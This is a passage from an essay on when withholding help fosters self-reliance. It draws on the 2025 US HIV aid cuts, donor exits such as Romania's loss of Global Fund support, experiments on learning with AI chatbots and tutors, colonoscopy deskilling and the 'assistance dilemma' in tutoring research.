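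The fall in testing matters for the same reason. About 1.8 per cent of PEPFAR's tests were positive in both years. If the programme had dropped only the tests least likely to be positive, that share would have risen. The steady share suggests that it also lost tests that would have found infections, and that many of the 78,000 missing diagnoses represent people who have HIV and don't know it.

Prevention suffered more than treatment. In 62 countries, the number of people taking drugs that protect them from catching HIV fell by 38 per cent, or more than a million people, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Global HIV prevention declined drastically after White House aid cuts, U.N. finds*. The rise among pregnant women happened because the administration had made stopping transmission from mother to child a priority. A State Department official called PEPFAR's results "very, very good", while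 the head of an advocacy group called them "a five-alarm fire". Both were looking at the same data, but the official focused mainly on treatment and the advocate on testing and prevention.

It is harder to tell what happened to children. About 77,000 fewer received American-backed HIV treatment in the year to October 2025, a fall of around 14 per cent, according to SABC News' *Fewer children got US-backed HIV treatment after aid cuts* (2026). The State Department replied that fewer children were becoming infected and that numbers had been falling for four years. The researchers found that the decline was steeper than that trend in five countries, including Uganda, Zambia and Kenya. But some of the children may now be getting the same drugs from their own governments, which is the kind of self-reliance the policy was meant to produce. South Africa, which had the largest drop at about 30,000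 children, already paid for most of its own HIV programme.

The closures are better established. The AIDS research foundation amfAR surveyed organizations that had received PEPFAR money. The 166 that replied, from 46 countries, reported that cancelled grants had closed more than 1,700 clinics and other sites and put more than 16,000 full-time staff out of work. Ungar (2026), in *US actions harm global efforts to prevent and treat HIV*, notes that only about a quarter of the organizations answered. Those hit hardest may have had nobody left to reply, and those still receiving American money may have preferred not to, so the survey could understate or overstate the losses.

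The figures Cavalcanti's team cites for malaria and malnutrition are forecasts. A year of disrupted malaria supplies is projected to cause nearly 15 million more cases and 107,000 more deaths, and cutting treatment for severely malnourished children could cause 163,500 deaths a year. Many of the countries most at risk register few of their deaths, so researchers depend on household surveys that ask mothers which of their children have died. USAID paid for many of these surveys, and the cuts interrupted them.

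### Who paid instead

If donors had been paying for things that governments would otherwise have bought, governments should have replaced much of the lost money. In 2025 international funding for HIV fell by $1.6 billion, while domestic spending rose by 4 per cent, or about $0.4 billion, so low- and middle-income countries replaced about a quarter of the loss. Even that may overstate governments' response, because domestic spending had already risen by about 2 per cent in 2024, before the freeze, and the figure includes private spending. A health advocate told SABC News that families in one part of Kenya now have to pay for tests that used to be free.

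Governments promised to spend more on HIV in the following years. In July 2025, 25 of 60 countries expected to raise their HIV budgets for 2026, by about $180 million in total, according to Press Portal's *Global AIDS Update Highlights Funding Crisis* (2025). A year later, UNAIDS listed more than 55 countries with planned increases. Uganda, Ethiopia, Angola and Côte d'Ivoire reported increases of more than 10 per cent, and Kenya, Nigeria, Tanzania and Zambia reported smaller ones.

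A 10 per cent rise in government spending does little where donors pay for nearly everything. In western and central Africa, foreign money covered about 90 per cent of HIV treatment in 2024. If a government there pays $10 million of a $100 million programme, a 10 per cent rise adds $1 million. Replacing a tenth of the $90 million in foreign money would take another $9 million, nearly doubling the government's spending.

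Some governments found money for health more broadly. Nigeria's parliament added $200 million to the 2025 health budget to make up for lost American aid, and Ghana lifted a cap that had kept part of its health insurance levy from reaching the insurance fund. South Africa's treasury released 753 million rand (about $42 million), roughly a tenth of what PEPFAR had been spending there each year. These commitments do not guarantee that clinics receive the money. In Nigeria, the number of people receiving preventive HIV drugs still fell by more than half in 2025.

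Whether the increases last will depend partly on debt. Twenty-eight African countries spend more on debt than on health. Winnie Byanyima, who heads UNAIDS, said in July 2026 that "the era of relying on international aid is over". That is close to the State Department's position, but she wants creditors to restructure debts so that governments can afford to take over.

Making medicines locally is a longer-term hope. In October 2025 the African Union's public health agency launched a data platform to help build drug manufacturing on the continent, but that is still a long way from producing the drugs. A health ministry that leaves a donor's purchasing system may also get fewer pills for its money. UNAIDS found that countries paid more on average for standard HIV drugs when they bought them with domestic money than when they bought through international channels, which can bargain for many countries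 at once. The American strategy keeps pooled purchasing for this reason, but it also aims to win markets for American manufacturers, which could make it harder for African factories to find customers.

The largest gap is in services that governments never paid for. In 12 countries with detailed accounts, organizations run by people with HIV and others at high risk got 99.4 per cent of their money from abroad. A survey of 79 such organizations found that services for gay men had fallen by 85 per cent and services for sex workers by 82 per cent. Sixty-six countries outlaw gay sex, and 168 outlaw some aspect of sex work. These countries' governments could probably afford some of the services but have little wish to provide them.

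### Planned exits

Other donors have tried to leave more gradually. Under Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, the poorest governments pay 20 cents a dose. As a country's income rises, its share of the price goes up by 15 per cent a year, and once its average income passes about $1,800 a person, it has eight years to take over the full cost. This gradual transition softens the penalty on success that a family can face when help ends at a threshold.

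The results have varied by country. Sri Lanka and Bhutan kept vaccinating more than nine in ten infants after Gavi's support ended. Oil revenue raised Angola's income above Gavi's limit while its clinics were still weak. In several later years Angola gave basic vaccines to only about half of its infants, and Gavi offered it help again. Gavi uses the income limit to judge whether a government can afford vaccines, but the limit doesn't measure whether the country has the nurses and refrigerators to deliver them.

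Romania's experience with the Global Fund, which pays for work on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, was worse. The Fund gave Romania about $37.7 million for HIV between 2003 and June 2010, then stopped because the country had relatively few infections and a growing economy. IDPC's *The impact of transition from Global Fund support to governmental funding* (2016) reports that there was no plan for anyone else to pay, and that services collapsed, especially those giving clean needles to people who inject drugs. HIV prevalence in this group was 1.1 per cent in 2009, 6.9 per cent in 2012 and 53 per cent in 2013. The Eurasian Harm Reduction Association's *The impact of the Global Fund's Eligibility Policy* reports a smaller rise, from 3.3 per cent in 2009 to 27.5 per cent in 2013. Both increases are steep, though the figures probably come from different samples of drug users.

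The end of the grant may not have been the only cause. According to *Update on HIV in Western Europe*, new diagnoses among people who inject drugs rose from 9 in 2010 to 108 in 2011 in Romania, and from 22 to 245 in Greece, which had no Global Fund grant to lose. Romanian drug users were also switching from heroin to new stimulants, which people inject more often. But Greek officials blamed the outbreak there on too few clean needles and long waits for heroin substitutes, which supports the view that a shortage of needles is dangerous even when no donor's exit caused it. Most of Europe had no such outbreak, and *Report Expert Meeting Romania (2013)* counted 25 countries with stable or falling rates.

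Romania lost its grant because it had become richer, so its government could have bought needles. The government also knew when the grant would end, but it had not committed to spending money on drug users. Five years later, Bulgaria was in the same position. EHRN's *The impact of the Global Fund's withdrawal on harm reduction programmes* (2015) found that the Fund was leaving with no transition plan and that the Bulgarian government had not committed enough money to prevention. Fiji prepared more. According to Aidspan's *When Global Fund support ends*, it used a transition grant from the Fund to work out how the government would pay for tuberculosis care afterwards.

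These cases suggest that notice helps only if somebody has agreed to take over each service before the donor leaves. They also show that a state can become self-reliant while some of its citizens lose help they cannot replace. Drug users in Bucharest had no control over the health budget, just as children in Busia had none over the deworming fee.

### Why it is too early to judge self-reliance

About 3 million people received HIV support through national governments instead of outside groups in late 2025, according to HealthDay's *AIDS Relief Program Sees Drops in Testing and Diagnoses After Disruptions* (2026). The State Department counts this as progress in "country self-reliance". Moving a nurse from a charity's payroll to a ministry's may be a useful step, but if Washington still pays her salary, nobody has yet tested whether the ministry can manage without US money.

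HIV treatment has barely been tested without American support. The United States still provided 74 per cent of donor governments' money for HIV in 2025, and its promise to pay in full for frontline workers and supplies lasted until 30 September 2026. The number of people on treatment held steady, which shows that the system survived a short interruption but not that it could survive the end of American support.

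It is also unclear why governments replaced so little of the lost money in 2025. They may have lacked the means, not cared enough about the services, or already fixed their budgets for the year. Tax records will not settle Deaton's argument quickly either, because a government that decides to raise more revenue needs time to pass the laws and collect the money.

Researchers could learn more by comparing countries that depended heavily on USAID with similar countries that did not, before and after 2025. They would have to account for other donors' cuts, which came at the same time. They would also need good data, but PEPFAR, which used to publish results quarterly, released none between Trump's return to office and April 2026.

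The sudden end of US aid may have made self-reliance harder. A ministry that wants to take over a clinic needs its staff, its patient records and a drug supply. If the nurses have found other work and the clinic has closed, the ministry has to rebuild what it could have taken over. Kenya's government has trained staff to fill some of the gaps, but the community groups that used to track children who missed treatment have not fully recovered.

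## AI assistants that give answers and AI tutors that give hints

Parents, nurses and aid agencies can help others only as much as their time and money allow. An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT has almost no such limit. It can answer a pupil's hundredth question as fully as the first, so little except the pupil's restraint stops it from doing all the homework. Researchers can also instruct a chatbot to help in one particular way, for example by giving hints but never answers. This makes different kinds of help easier to compare than in the block-building replication, where even trained tutors often departed from their instructions.

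### Maths practice in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) compared two chatbots with ordinary study among nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on a set of problems and then sat an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

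The researchers varied only how classes practiced, and assigned classes to each method at random. Some classes used their textbooks and notes. Others used GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT and gave answers on request. The rest used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. It also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, a leading model in 2023.

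| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base (answers) | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor (hints) | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils with GPT Base scored about 50 per cent higher than the textbook group in practice but 17 per cent lower in the exam. Those with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice and about the same in the exam. Hints prevented the harm, but the pupils who received them did not learn measurably more than the textbook group. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have wrongly concluded that both chatbots improved learning.

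Bastani and colleagues think GPT Base harmed pupils' learning because pupils used it as a crutch. The message they sent it most often was "What is the answer?" The chatbot could also have taught them wrong methods, since it was right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it for answers to the practice problems. In that case, pupils should have done worst in the exam on problems whose practice versions it usually got wrong. The researchers found little sign of this for errors of reasoning, which made up most of its mistakes.

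The pupils misjudged the effect of this help. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. People have little reason to ask for less help if they cannot tell that it is leaving them worse off.

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor was given the solutions and withheld them from pupils, so the trial cannot show which of these two differences protected the pupils. The exam also came straight after the practice, so it is weak evidence of what pupils knew at the end of the year.

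### Programmers learning a new library

Adults who learn on the job have to finish the work as well as learn from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers, nearly all with at least four years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that lets a program do several things at once, which none of them had used before. All of them could read the instructions and search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

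The programmers who had the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper puts the gap at 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, though everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time.

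The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had made more errors while working, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them themselves. Shen and Tamkin think this is how the programmers learned, since some of the errors arise only when somebody misunderstands how Trio works.

The researchers also watched recordings of the screens and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

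| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
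| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people in the last three rows did about as well as those without AI, or better. They all tried to understand the code, whoever wrote it. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores.

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or able, and so would have done well with any tool. The table therefore suggests how to use an assistant and still learn, but it does not prove that copying these habits would work.

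The researchers told everyone to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. This gave people little reason to learn Trio and probably made them rely on the assistant. But the assistant was a chatbot that people had to question, while newer tools write and run code with far less human involvement. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to harm learning more.

### Giving up sooner

Children in Leonard's experiment gave up sooner after an adult had taken over their puzzles. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested for a similar effect in American adults. In three online trials with 1,222 people in total, a randomly chosen group worked through a series of problems with a chatbot, and the rest worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants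 could skip any problem without penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Trial | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but anyone with a chatbot could pass by asking it for answers. They excluded 43 of 163 people without AI and only 6 of 191 with it, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. The second trial screened everyone beforehand with easy problems and no help. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

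The remaining effect is still notable after about ten minutes of help. The chatbot was GPT-5, and the researchers had given it the correct solutions, so the harm in the Turkish classes was probably not limited to an older model that made many mistakes.

In the second trial, 61 per cent of people with the chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had never had AI. As with GPT Tutor, hints seem to have neither harmed nor improved later performance. But people who had the chatbot and ignored it solved 89 per cent, well above those who never had one. Ignoring the chatbot could not have improved their fractions, so they were probably better or keener solvers to begin with, even though the screening problems had not shown it. Existing differences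 may also partly explain the poor results of those who asked for answers.

Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds makes a minute's work seem long, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. A simpler explanation is that participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so after watching an AI do fractions, they may have seen no point in doing them by hand for the same money. The researchers tested people immediately, so it is not known whether the reluctance lasts until the next day.

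### Students who learned more with AI

A longer experiment with students found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which rooms could use AI. All the students then took a short test without aids. About a week later, they took a second test and wrote a second essay, again without aids. They had not known that the second session would include more tests.

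| | No AI while studying | AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 53.9% |

The same-day gain is about as large as studies of human tutoring usually find. The gain a week later is only borderline significant, but graders also rated the second essays of students who had been allowed AI about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Students in the AI rooms broke the rules more often on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating explains about a fifth of the same-day gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

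Of the students who used ChatGPT, 61 per cent used it to explain things, 9 per cent had it do the work, and most of the others did both. The few who had it do the work handed in better essays on the first day, but had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later. The students who were allowed to use AI also predicted its effect on their scores fairly accurately, unlike the pupils in Turkey.

Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments and also found that access to AI raised test scores a little, by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. The trials that found harm have had more attention than those that found gains. Many of the 14 experiments tested chatbots adapted for teaching, though, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary chatbots.

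The Middlebury students all had the same time limit, and both groups spent about the same amount of time on the task. Outside such an experiment, a student who finishes an essay in ten minutes with AI may learn less just because she spends less time on it.

The kind of learning probably matters more. A chatbot can teach a student what gene editing is by explaining it clearly, but she learns to add fractions mainly by adding them, and a chatbot that adds them for her takes away that practice. This would explain why AI helped at Middlebury but did harm in the trials with fractions and maths problems.

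*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, describes trials with mixed results. In one, by Barcaui, 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional means, and the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another, with 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers knew.

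Results from workplaces are just as mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. An expert can see why the assistant's draft is better than her own, but a beginner may not.

### Tutors that hold back the answer

If the harm comes from getting answers, a chatbot that withholds them should do better, and companies now offer this as an option. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes ChatGPT's Study Mode, which asks questions and gives hints step by step, and Guided Learning in Google's Gemini, which explains an idea gradually and checks whether the user has understood. As of October 2025, neither had been systematically tested in live classrooms, so the best evidence comes from similar tutors that researchers built themselves.

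Some AI-written hints have done better than GPT Tutor. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who received maths hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who received no help. Gains from hints written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains from ChatGPT's. This was an easier comparison than in the Turkish experiment with GPT Tutor, where pupils without a chatbot still had textbooks and notes.

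The Harvard physics lecturer Gregory Kestin and his colleagues told their AI tutor to keep its messages short, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try for themselves first. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that students learned more with the tutor than in a class built around active learning. Because the comparison was with active learning, this is strong evidence that a well-designed AI tutor can teach. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) also reports a favourable result in British classrooms for Google's tutoring model, which was instructed to lead pupils to find their own mistakes.

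Two trials compared guided AI with ordinary AI. *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) taught construction students a five-step method for questioning a chatbot. These students did better than students who worked from slides on tasks that required deeper thinking, while students who used the chatbot without the method did no better than the slides group. The guided students also took longer, so some of their gain may come from the extra time. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), people learned more in a purpose-built AI environment than with a plain assistant, by about 0.56 standard deviations. The advantage over an assistant told to behave like a teacher was 0.34, but the trial was too small to rule out no difference. A few lines of instructions to an ordinary assistant may therefore provide much of the benefit.

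We don't know from these studies how many people will choose a tutor that withholds the answer when the ordinary chatbot is one click away. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and another member of staff kept pupils off other websites. Nobody does this at home, and most participants in Liu's second trial went straight for the answers. Liu and colleagues call optional tutoring modes "band-aids" for this reason. The Middlebury students were more restrained, but they had signed up for a study on learning and had a financial reason to do well on the tests.

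Good AI tutors also depend on teachers, who wrote the notes that GPT Tutor used. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes a later experiment in a chain of Turkish private schools with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the maths trial, thinks that many of the teachers let AI produce lesson plans and homework with very little input, and that the quality was not good enough. The study is still a draft.

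### Doctors after the software is switched off

The people in these trials were learning something new. For experts, the worry is that they will lose skills they already have. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves, and in trials doctors found more adenomas with the software than without it.

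In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined how doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI after becoming used to it. They compared 1,443 patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the three months before or after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, gives the plausible range for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

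If the software caused the fall, doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients in every hundred when they worked without it. But the study compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups of doctors. The patients in the second period may have been healthier in ways the researchers did not measure, or the doctors may have been busier. Every centre introduced the software, so there was no comparison centre to show whether detection was falling anyway. The researchers stress these limits, according to Scimex, a science news service.

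Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, suggests the opposite. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its findings "a reassuring signal". Software that marks adenomas could plausibly teach a doctor to spot them, as an experienced colleague might, or let the doctor stop looking carefully. The evidence does not yet show which happens more often.

### Which skills still matter if the assistant stays

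In all these experiments, participants lose access to the assistant, but most people expect to keep theirs. If they do, some skills may stop mattering. Shen and Tamkin, for example, expect programmers to have less need to remember the exact wording of commands. Losing a skill is a problem mainly when the assistant cannot replace it.

Checking the assistant's work is one such skill. A Turkish pupil who copied every answer from GPT Base would have got about half of them right, compared with the 28 per cent that pupils managed with textbooks. An assistant that is wrong half the time can therefore still do better than its user, who then has no way of knowing which half is wrong. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a programmer who never learned to find errors will miss the ones that remain. In the Trio experiment, finding errors was the skill that suffered most.

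People also need skills for when the machine fails. Bastani and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration advising pilots to use the autopilot less so that they could still fly safely without it. A doctor whose software fails during a colonoscopy is in a similar position, though she can at least postpone her remaining patients.

Other skills matter because later ones depend on them. Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra, even though a calculator can do fractions. Persistence may matter even more widely, since people need it to learn almost anything, but no trial has yet lasted long enough to show whether using AI gradually reduces it.

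Calculators caused the same worry decades ago. In 1986 the education researchers Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and often improved them. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold children back, perhaps because they were still learning the arithmetic the calculator did for them. These results are encouraging for AI assistants if pupils learn the basics first. But a pupil can paste a whole problem into a chatbot without reading it, while a calculator user still has to read the problem and decide what to calculate.

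## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Calculators mostly left pupils' arithmetic intact, while answers from GPT Base left Turkish pupils worse at maths. The table compares the eight cases on the same points to help explain such differences. Two cases have two rows each, because sleep training and life in an institution had different results, as did free nets and free deworming pills.

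| Case | What helpers withheld | Could the recipient do it with effort? | Did doing it build a lasting ability? | What failure cost | How help ended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden blocks | Any step the child could manage | Yes, after some teaching | Unknown, tested the same day | A few minutes | Tutor faded it within one lesson | No better than other teaching in the replication |
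| Puzzles | The finished puzzle | Perhaps, but they were hard | Unknown beyond the next task | Almost nothing | After two puzzles | Children gave up sooner if an adult had solved the puzzles |
| Orphanages | A steady carer who responded | No | No | Lasting loss of ability | It had hardly begun | Foster care still gave an advantage at 18 |
| Sleep training | Some answers to crying at night | Often, from about six months | Unclear | Some distressing nights | Over days or weeks | No lasting harm or gain by age six |
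| Bed nets | The subsidy, from some families | Few could pay full price | Yes, using a net taught its value | Malaria | One gift, then an offer at $2.30 | Free nets did not reduce later buying |
| Deworming pills | Free pills | Probably, at $0.30 a child | No | Worms, for neighbours too | A fee after two or three years | 19% treated with a fee, 75% without |
| Cash and cows | Help after a set date | Yes, once they had the asset | Yes, for many | Sliding back into poverty | On a date set in advance | Gains lasted ten years in West Bengal |
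| Aid to governments | Aid above an income line | Some could | Disputed | Slower growth, weaker services | Under a published rule, or with notice | Losing aid slowed growth, but Taiwan and Botswana thrived |
| US cuts in 2025 | Most aid programmes | Some governments, for some services | Too early to tell | Missed infections, closed clinics | Without notice | HIV treatment held up, prevention fell |
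| AI assistants | The answer, from some users | Usually | Probably, for fractions and finding errors | A wrong practice answer | Suddenly, before a test | Answers mostly did harm, explanations sometimes helped |

Withholding help clearly left people better off in only two cases, the puzzles and the AI assistants. In both, the people who did worse had been given the finished result, while teaching and hints did not have this effect. People who got no help did not end up clearly more able, in any of the cases, than people whose help left them something to do.

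### Six conditions

The differences between the rows suggest that withholding help, or part of it, makes people more self-reliant when:

1. The task is within their reach.
2. They lack practice, and not an input such as money, a tool or an adult who talks to them.
3. They can survive failing and undo the damage.
4. Other support stays in place.
5. They will need the ability later.
6. They share the aim of becoming self-reliant.

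We can make six conditions fit almost any ten results, so it is more useful to test each one against a case that it doesn't easily fit.

Whether a task is within the recipient's reach explains why babies in Bucharest gained nothing from fending for themselves, while most adults without a chatbot could still add fractions. South Korea is harder to explain. It turned to exports once American grants began to shrink, but in the 1950s, when American aid paid for most of its imports, an observer would probably have concluded that it could not earn the dollars itself. A helper who is already doing the work can't tell from the results what the recipient could do alone, just as parents underestimate a child they have never let close her own jacket. The helper may have to step back a little to find out, and be ready to return.

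A pupil learning fractions needs practice, while a family without a bed net needs an input. Some gifts provide both. A year of sleeping under a free net taught the family what it was worth, and cows gave women in Bangladesh more work to do. Instead of sorting help into practice and inputs, it may be better to ask whether a gift leaves the recipient with more or less to do.

Failure had minor consequences for a child who could not open a box but serious ones for a patient whose clinic closed. Yet some of the abilities most worth keeping are ones where failure is dangerous. A pilot who never flies by hand will be least prepared when the autopilot fails. Helpers can sometimes solve this problem by making failure safer instead of taking over. Pilots can practise in a simulator, and a doctor could search the bowel herself before she turns the software on. The helper also has to consider who else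 could be harmed, because a family that refuses a deworming pill also exposes its neighbours to worms.

The contrast between sleep-trained babies and babies in institutions is the best reason to think that other support matters. The young Ugandans who did well on unsupervised grants seem to be an exception, but their fellow group members may have given them the support a coach would have.

In extreme cases, it is easy to judge whether people will need an ability later. Nobody has to learn to manage smallpox now that it is gone. But helpers are often poor at predicting which abilities will matter. Bandhan trained families in West Bengal to keep livestock, and much of their lasting gain came from jobs elsewhere. This is a reason to protect general abilities such as persistence and to let people choose what to work on.

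The sixth condition fits the Turkish pupils who kept asking for the answer and the Kenyan government that sold the same reform to the World Bank four times. Taiwan fits it less well, because American officials pressed its government to reform trade and paid it extra to do so, and the reforms lasted. Some Taiwanese officials may have wanted the reforms already. If they did not, then outsiders can occasionally impose an aim that recipients adopt once they see the results. Parents rely on this all the time, since few three-year-olds want to be self-reliant in general, though many insist on doing up their own zip.

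### The assistance dilemma

Researchers who build computer tutors have been looking for nearly twenty years for a general rule on when to give help and when to withhold it, a question Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named the "assistance dilemma" in 2007. According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a definition from their research centre, students who get little help have to work things out for themselves but may flounder and waste time. Those who get a lot of help receive information they would not have found, but they may pay less attention and forget it sooner. Koedinger and Aleven want to measure how much help is best for a given goal and state of knowledge, and they do not expect either giving or withholding help to be best in every case. Pavlik and Koedinger pursued a formula for this in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*.

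A made-up example shows how a formula could work. Suppose a pupil gains 10 points of learning from solving a problem alone, 1 point from trying and failing, and 4 points from watching somebody solve it. If her chance of solving it is one in three, trying is worth 4 points on average, the same as watching. If her chance is better than that, the tutor should hold back. Now suppose that failing instead sets her back 20 points. The tutor should then hold back only if her chance is above 80 per cent. A helper should therefore weigh the conditions against one another rather than treat them as an equally weighted checklist.

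The evidence on when to reduce help is mixed. Many studies have found that detailed guidance helps beginners but hinders more advanced learners. McLaren, van Gog and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the assistance dilemma*, compared four kinds of teaching material and found that worked examples, in which students study a finished solution, took the least time and mental effort relative to what students learned. But to the researchers' surprise, the best materials did not depend on how much students already knew. If that result holds generally, reducing help as students improve may matter less than teachers assume.

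Even whether help appears beneficial or harmful can depend on the analysis. *Does help help?* (Beck, Chang and colleagues, 2008) evaluated help in a tutoring program with three methods. Help appeared harmful under two of them, but under the third it improved both performance on the current problem and long-term learning. Beck and colleagues trust the third method most, though they were also introducing it. Economists who study aid and growth have had similar trouble.

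The example also treats the pupil's chance of success as fixed, but it may depend on what she expects the tutor to do. Suppose she has a 50 per cent chance if she tries hard, but only 20 per cent if she thinks the tutor will soon show her the answer. At 50 per cent, trying is worth 5.5 points, so the tutor should hold back. At 20 per cent, it is worth only 2.8, so the tutor shows her the answer, and next time she expects it again. A tutor who follows the formula correctly at every step could therefore keep her from learning. Buchanan's Samaritan's dilemma describes this problem, but in his game the recipient only chooses how hard to work and never becomes more able. A general rule for helping would need to cover both how recipients respond to expected help and how their ability grows, and neither the education researchers nor the economists seem to have one.

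### Taking over does clearer harm than good timing does good

Taking over did measurable harm in the puzzle experiment and in several of the chatbot trials, but well-timed help rarely had a measurable benefit. Contingent help had no advantage in the block-building replication, training Dutch teachers to give it did not raise test scores, and GPT Tutor's hints only matched a textbook. There are exceptions to both findings. Harvard's physics tutor beat a good class, and three-year-olds whose tutor demonstrated every step did as well on their own as the other children. Still, a parent or teacher who avoids finishing the job probably gets most of the benefit that researchers have been able to detect, even without timing hints perfectly.

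Hints may discourage children who did not ask for them. *Here, Let Me Do It for You* (Sierksma and Brummelman, 2025) reports three experiments with 619 Dutch children aged seven to nine. In the first, each child tried six puzzles on a laptop and was told that three answers were right, whatever the true score. The computer then said that the researcher thought the child needed the correct answer, a hint or no help with the next puzzle, though the choice was random. Across the three experiments, children who got either kind of help felt less competent, liked the task less and felt more in need of help. In the third, they also took on fewer challenges. Hints had largely the same effects as answers, although children disliked getting answers more than getting hints.

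The effects were modest and may partly reflect how the children got the help. A child who had just heard that half her answers were wrong, and then that the researcher thought she needed no help, had in effect received a compliment, which may have widened the gap. Leonard's children, whom an adult taught without any such announcement, persisted as long as those who got no teaching. A helper could avoid implying a low opinion by waiting for the child to ask, but the children who most need help tend to ask least.

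This pattern comes from teaching, where leaving a task unfinished does little harm. American agencies took over much of the work of treating HIV in Africa. Ellerman's criticism of such agencies may be right, but many patients would have died while a ministry learned to do the work.

### Ending help suddenly and ending it gradually

Most of the experiments stopped help suddenly, but the help had lasted only minutes or hours, so nobody had arranged their life around it. The experiments are therefore poor evidence about what happens when help stops after ten years. The losses in 2025 followed sudden cuts to aid, so they are equally poor evidence against ending aid slowly.

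Two ways of ending aid can cost a donor the same amount but place very different demands on a government. Suppose a clinic costs $100,000 a year, and the donor that has been paying for all of it has $450,000 left to spend. The donor could pay in full for four and a half years and then leave, and the government would have to take on the whole $100,000 a year at once. Or it could pay $90,000 in the first year, $80,000 in the second and so on down to $10,000 in the ninth, so that the government's share rises by only $10,000 each year. Under the second plan, the donor would also find out early whether the government will pay, while there is still money to change course.

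Withdrawing help gradually can still fail, as Gavi's exit from Angola did, and advance notice alone did not save Romania's needle services. Gradual withdrawal works only if the recipient gradually takes over what the helper stops doing, and the helper checks that this is happening.

None of the experiments in the eight cases ended the same help suddenly for some people and gradually for others, so we don't know how much difference it makes to end help gradually rather than suddenly. Comparisons between countries can't answer this, because donors tend to leave gradually when they expect a country to cope.

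### Where parenting and aid part ways

Children mature, so a three-year-old who can't zip her jacket will almost certainly be able to at seven, whether her father waits while she tries or zips it for her every morning. Parents can therefore hold back, try again in a month and get the timing wrong without doing much harm. For the same reason, a child's progress after her parents step back is weak evidence that stepping back caused it.

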